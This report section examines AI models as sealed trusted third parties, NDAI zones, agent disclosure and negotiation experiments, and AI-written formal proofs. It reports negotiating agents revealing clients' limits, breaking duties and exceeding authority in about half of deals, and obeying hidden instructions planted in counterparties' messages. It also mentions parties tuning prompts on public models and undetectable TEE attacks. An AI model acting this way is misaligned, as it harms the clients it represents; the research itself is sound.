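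## Experiments in which AI supplies the missing part

The equipment in the previous section would measure chip-hours, network traffic and power, but many agreements depend on things that no instrument can measure, such as whether two laboratories are pursuing the same idea or whether an invention is worth its price. Somebody has to read the material and judge it, and neither side wants the other to do it. A capable AI model in a sealed environment might be able to judge the material and then delete what it has read. People can't forget what they have read, and ordinary software can't make the judgment, so this is the strongest argument that AI capability is a bottleneck for some coordination tools.

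### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, call such an arrangement a trusted capable model environment. As in their simple comparison of two people's wealth, the parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The arrangement needs three properties:

- Statelessness: the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so private data cannot come out later.
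- Controlled information flow: the parties fix in advance what may enter and leave, and can verify that the environment is running the agreed model and prompt.
- A trustworthy and capable model: it does the task well enough to satisfy everyone involved and does not favour any of them.

In one example, research groups may be working on the same question, which matters a lot to students who need publications to graduate. Each group submits a list of its projects, and the model may output only yes or no on whether they compete. In another, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The model processes the company's code and database, and the regulator sees a one-word answer.

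A one-word answer limits how much information can leak, but only if the parties also limit the number of questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million.

Shumailov and colleagues compare their proposal with MPC by imagining two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company writes a 1 for every group it targets and a 0 for the rest. If the lists are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 1. MPC can probably do this calculation with fewer computing resources than a language model would need to answer the question. But MPC needs more resources as the companies add age groups and other attributes, while the model needs roughly the same amount.

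The only known way to express a question like "Do these projects compete?" as a list of multiplications is to write out an entire language model. In principle, the parties could run that model under secure multi-party computation (MPC) or homomorphic encryption. They would then not have to trust a trusted execution environment (TEE), but they would need far more computation. With any of these protections, they still need a model that can answer the question.

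A sealed model offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, because its users can rely only on the safeguards around it and their tests of the model. Shumailov and colleagues think some of this weakness is permanent, because a question in ordinary language has no exact mathematical function to check the answer against. For example, two honest researchers might disagree about whether their projects compete.

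The choice of model creates another difficulty. A dishonest party can practise on a copy of a public model until it finds wording that produces the answer it wants. If the model is secret, the other side cannot easily check which model is running. A zero-knowledge proof like FlashProve's could confirm that the agreed model is running, but the parties still could not inspect it for bias.

Even with a sufficiently capable model, the proposal would still need better hardware. Shumailov and colleagues want chips that cannot alter the model, that restrict which data it can read, and that let outsiders verify what the hardware is doing. Existing trusted execution environments (TEEs) can imitate these features, but only with awkward routines such as switching the chip off and on to clear its memory.

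In January 2025 the model was also a problem. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check whether three-colour colourings of a network were valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. They used a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, and the model was right only 35 per cent of the time. It accepted 14 per cent of the valid colourings, and 83 per cent of those it accepted were valid. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the colourings were valid, so a program that accepted every colouring would have been right about twice as often.

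Shumailov and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not capable enough. The puzzle has exact rules, and a few lines of ordinary code can check a colouring perfectly. Models wrote correct checking code more often than they gave correct answers, so the researchers suggest combining models with code. The test did not cover the unstructured questions for which they propose using a model, and models have improved greatly since.

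### Selling an idea without giving it away

The NDAI zone, whose name is a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), applies the same approach to bargaining. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. An invention might be worth 100 with an investor's help but only 40 if the inventor develops it alone. The investor will not pay for an idea she has not seen, but once she has seen it, she can use it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and keeps his 40, and they miss out on a joint gain of 60.

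An NDAI zone changes this as follows:

1. The inventor gives his AI agent a full description of the invention. The investor gives hers a maximum budget.
2. Inside a TEE, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, which works out what it is worth.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the description to the investor and the payment to the inventor together.
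5. If either refuses, the TEE deletes everything.

Without a deal, the inventor still has 40 and the investor has nothing. If the agents split the gain of 60 equally, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. In general, an inventor who could earn a fraction α of the value alone receives (1 + α)/2 of it. Hiding part of the invention would shrink the amount they share, so full disclosure becomes the inventor's best choice.

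The calculation assumes that both sides know what the inventor could earn alone. If he could convince the other side that this was 60 rather than 40, he would get 80, and some of the bargaining losses described in the theory section could recur.

It also assumes that the TEE is secure. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting more valuable secrets among TEEs from several providers. Suppose each break-in has a 20 per cent chance of detection, and each provider that takes part in a detected theft pays a penalty of 10 million. A single provider would profit from stealing any secret worth more than 2.5 million. If five providers had to collude and share the proceeds, they would profit only from secrets worth more than about 103 million.

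This protection disappears if nobody can detect the break-in, and the formula then gives a safe value of zero, however many providers take part. Researchers have shown that one attack on TEEs, Battering RAM, can be carried out without leaving a trace. The formula also treats break-ins as independent, although the same kind of weakness has affected both Intel's and AMD's processors.

A limited TEE could still help if the inventor can reveal part of an idea. Suppose the TEE is safe only for secrets worth up to 60, and the whole idea is worth 100. The inventor reveals a part worth 60, receives 70 per cent of that (42), and earns 16 by developing the rest alone. His total is 58, compared with 40 if he developed the whole idea alone.

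Stephenson and colleagues also ask how good the agents have to be. The budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one of their cases, the investor profits on average until payment errors reach 0.4, on a scale where the most valuable invention is worth 1. A budget cap raises that threshold to 0.6.

This tolerance applies to errors in payment. The model assumes that the investor's agent can recognise a good invention, the task for which AI capability matters most. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow as inventions become more complex, and that this could substantially reduce the gains. They also expect institutional inertia, distrust of the agents and cost to slow adoption, so they do not think better AI is enough.

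Zero-knowledge proofs are a poor substitute for an AI agent that can see the whole invention, because the buyer has to know which questions to ask. In one example, a buyer receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. She thinks she is buying a forklift, but it is an elephant. The agent would notice this. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped a rival programme.

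### Forgetting as a commitment

Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that the ability to forget is useful well beyond the sale of inventions. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and others can see that someone has taken it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could give an AI agent a similar ability.

In one example, a shopkeeper sells the same item to a customer on two successive days. The customer values it the same on both days, and that value is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. If the customer buys on the first day, the shopkeeper learns that he values the item highly and raises the price. The customer expects this, so he is reluctant to buy on the first day. The shopkeeper therefore charges 30 that day, and only customers who value the item at 60 or more buy it. On the second day he charges those customers 60 and everyone else 30. His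 revenue over the two days averages 45. If he could not remember the customer, he would charge 50 each day and average 50 in total.

The shopkeeper gains 5, but the customer's average benefit falls from 32.5 to 25, so together they are worse off. A tool that lets one party commit does not necessarily help the other.

Schlegel and Sun also apply the idea to war. Two countries may fight because each hides its strength and they disagree about who would win. Revealing a secret weapon could settle the disagreement but would also let the enemy prepare for it. If each side's general could inspect the other's forces, negotiate, and then forget what he had seen, the countries might reach an agreement without fighting.

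The information barrier that engineers built to check plutonium did something similar for a few measurable quantities. Judging an army's chances would require something closer to a general's understanding, so this use would need very capable AI. It would also need a TEE that neither army could break into, wherever the machine was kept.

### Whether agents disclose when it is safe

An NDAI zone is useful only if the agents take advantage of it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) first tried NDAI zones in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The secrets were the players' intentions and planned moves. AI players with NDAI zones formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary negotiation, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more alliances, because nothing from failed talks could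 leak.

Bottazzi and Park suspected that the agents could not tell whether they were protected and so did not use the protection. Another possible explanation is that players judge one another partly by past conversations, and deleting failed talks removes some of that record.

They then tested their suspicion directly. An AI agent cannot look at the computer it runs on. It has only the text in its prompt and the results of any tools it uses. In the experiment, each agent represented an inventor and received one message, in which a buyer's agent asked for the full technical details. Every prompt explained the NDAI idea, mentioned that real TEEs are imperfect, and told the agent to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. The agents worked under four conditions:

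- The prompt stated that there was no TEE and that messages might leak.
- The prompt stated that the agent was inside a TEE.
- The prompt made the same claim, and a tool reported a valid attestation.
- The prompt made the same claim, and the tool reported a failed attestation.

Bottazzi and Park ran each of ten models five times on each of ten inventions under each condition, for 2,000 runs. Another AI model compared each reply with a list of the invention's secret details and scored it from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

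| Model | No TEE | TEE claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
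| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure by almost half. A passing attestation added very little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Seven disclosed more than they had on the claim alone, and three disclosed less. A failed attestation made every model disclose less than it had with no TEE. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models reliably respond to danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety, which an NDAI zone requires.

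Part of this asymmetry is reasonable. The agent relied on a tool's report instead of checking a signature itself, and whoever controls the computer may control the tool. Suppose an agent is initially 50 per cent confident that the TEE is genuine, a genuine TEE passes the check 99 per cent of the time, and a fake passes 90 per cent of the time. A pass should then raise the agent's confidence only to 52 per cent, while a failure should lower it to 9 per cent. However, this does not explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 70 per cent less after a pass. More than half of their replies in that condition disclosed nothing, so they may have handled the tool badly.

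There is some evidence that more capable models do better. For OpenAI, Google and xAI, the experiment included an older and a newer model, and the newer one always responded more favourably to a passing attestation. But the two Claude models belong to the same generation, and the larger, Opus, disclosed much less than Sonnet, which seems to reflect a difference in caution more than in ability.

The inventor could also avoid the problem by using ordinary software to check the attestation before sending in his agent, and then telling the agent to disclose everything. Bottazzi and Park suggest better prompts and further training, neither of which requires a more capable model. An agent that dealt with strangers unsupervised would still need a reliable way to check attestations on its own.

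The experiment was also limited because no agent ran in a TEE and the attestations were simulated. In a real NDAI zone, researchers could not read the replies to score them. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the ten models tested. Disclosure is only a rough measure of whether an agent recognises that it is safe. Each run ended after one reply, so it is unclear whether more disclosure would have led to better deals. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

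### Agents that bargain for a client

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built a broader test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which covers everyday negotiations such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. It has 252 situations, each with seven tactics by the other side. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome, which was sometimes to walk away, without breaking the client's limits, exceeding its authority or revealing the client's secrets.

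Liu tested 17 models with publicly available weights on 1,435 of the scenarios. Their success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. In 48 per cent of the 13,755 agreements they made, the agents broke at least one duty to the client. Depending on the model, agents revealed the client's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. In one case, an internet company offered a credit of $140. The best-performing model asked for $165 but added that its client would accept $145, and the client got $145.

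An NDAI zone would not prevent this loss. It deletes secrets when talks fail, but the other side's agent can still use them while bargaining. Agents also followed hidden instructions in the other side's messages, for example to supply a passport number, in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

A simple program with fixed rules succeeded in 92 per cent of the scenarios, more than any AI model. Its author knew how the benchmark generated the scenarios, so the comparison favours the program. Even so, haggling over a refund may not require better AI, since a fixed program can keep a number secret. Such a program could not judge an unfamiliar invention, but the benchmark does not test any agent on this.

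Larger models tended to do better. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the success rate rose from 25 per cent for the smallest model to 75 and 71 per cent for the two largest. Liu found no statistically significant trend with size, but each family had only five or six models, too few to detect any trend that wasn't almost perfect. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and neither extra instructions nor a program that blocked unauthorised deals raised its success rate significantly.

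Liu did not test the most capable commercial models, and switched off or minimised extended reasoning in the models that offer it, so the results are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. Liu also cites field trials in which AI agents traded for Anthropic's employees. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees did not notice the difference. If this holds more widely, a small firm with a weaker agent could lose money to a large one without realising it.

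### AI that writes proofs about code

AI can also help people build tools that contain no AI. The clearest opportunity is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Testing a program, even on a million inputs, can miss the one that leaks a secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance and reports that few software engineers could use the methods and that the work was extremely laborious. AI coding agents could make it practical on a large scale.

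Formal verification suits AI because a separate program, the proof checker, tests every step of a model's proof and rejects the proof if it is faulty. The British funder ARIA summed this up in a call for projects as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026).

Several groups are using AI to write proofs about real code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a system for verifying cryptographic programs already in use. Software translates a program from the language Rust into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Existing libraries supply the mathematics that the program should carry out. Two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, then write the missing proofs, and Lean checks them.

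Galois' *High Voltage* describes a more public test of speed. Galois and Math, Inc. aim to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections, as it runs in the Linux operating system. These lines establish a secure connection between two computers, and a successful proof would show that they follow the protocol and handle memory safely. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project.

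The Keystone project, which involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims at something closer to a trusted capable model environment. Its researchers want to build software for serving language models that comes with computer-checked guarantees. They are concerned, among other things, that such software could fail to separate the queries of different customers who share a chip. A sealed model that handled two rivals' secrets would need a guarantee of that separation. ARIA funds Keystone through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call in which some teams build and verify security-critical software and another team attacks it.

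According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. If AI can write proofs like these, the difficulty of a proof should no longer stop people from verifying a short cryptographic program.

### From a proof to an installed device

Mathematicians usually agree on the exact statement of an open problem before anyone solves it, but there is no agreed definition of what it means for a server to leak nothing. Tech Policy Press similarly contrasts mathematics, where anyone can download a proof and check it in minutes, with fields such as engineering.

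Somebody might prove that each of the three servers that added up salaries in the first section publishes only the sum of its column. The proof could be correct even if the server also saved every share to an unprotected backup, because the specification did not mention backups. An AI model could point out such omissions, but the parties would have to decide which risks matter to them.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists what else users of verified software may have to trust, including the proof checker, the hardware and the physical surroundings. A proof about the code in a TEE assumes that the chip protects its memory, so it would not stop anyone from inserting one of the interposers described earlier. Engineers can also verify a chip's design, but that does not show that the factory followed it. Manufacturing, certifying and installing the device would still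 take time, so faster proofs would shorten only part of the lead time.

A proof might also speed up vetting, because a rival would have to trust fewer people. A Chinese engineer who distrusted an American device's software could read the specification, run the proof checker herself, and compile the verified code, without having to trust the programmers or their AI. The Estonian finance ministry's reviewers, by contrast, had to rely on published peer review. Checking that the device ran the verified code would be as hard as before.

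### AI that designs the protocol

Verification helps only after someone has chosen a protocol. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* (2026) sets out how AI agents might make that choice themselves:

1. An agent turns its user's vague wishes into a security policy.
2. The agents negotiate a policy acceptable to all their users.
3. One component describes what an ideal trusted third party would do.
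4. Another finds a cryptographic protocol that achieves the same result without the third party, and proves it secure.
5. A third writes the program, and an auditor checks it against the protocol.

For the salary total, the ideal third party would receive three figures and announce only their sum. The protocol would be secret sharing, and the program would run on the three servers. ARIA's simplest agents would choose from a list of approved methods, which may be enough for this standard task. More capable agents would design protocols for new situations.

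This would address the shortage of specialists that cryptographers described in interviews. It would also create new risks, because an agent that negotiates in natural language can be manipulated in the same way as the agents in Liu's tests. ARIA asks whether agents should be free to use natural language with each other at all.

### What ARIA funds and when its Arena opens

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million and began with 14 short projects between December 2025 and February 2026. ARIA reports that one, by Kiran Gopinathan at Basis AI, was on formally verified coordination between AI agents, and that Enrico Bottazzi, who co-wrote the paper on the disclosure experiment, led another.

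The main funding is for open-source tools and basic research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA planned to fund 4 to 6 tool teams, 3 research centres and 4 to 12 other research teams. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, projects last 3 to 18 months and the autumn round closed on 31 October 2026, so results from that round will not appear before 2027.

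The programme's central test is the Arena, a physical space in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. The prize pool is several million pounds. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. Its partners, Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, have published an initial specification.

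ARIA's thesis proposes scoring agents on both how well they complete their tasks and how well they follow their security policies, because an agent that reveals nothing is perfectly secure but useless in an NDAI zone. The Arena will also let agents negotiate repeatedly against opponents trying to defeat them, which Bottazzi and Park's single-message test did not. The organisers could directly compare the effects of AI capability and security tools by running the same agent software with a weaker and a stronger model, then with better security tools but the same model.
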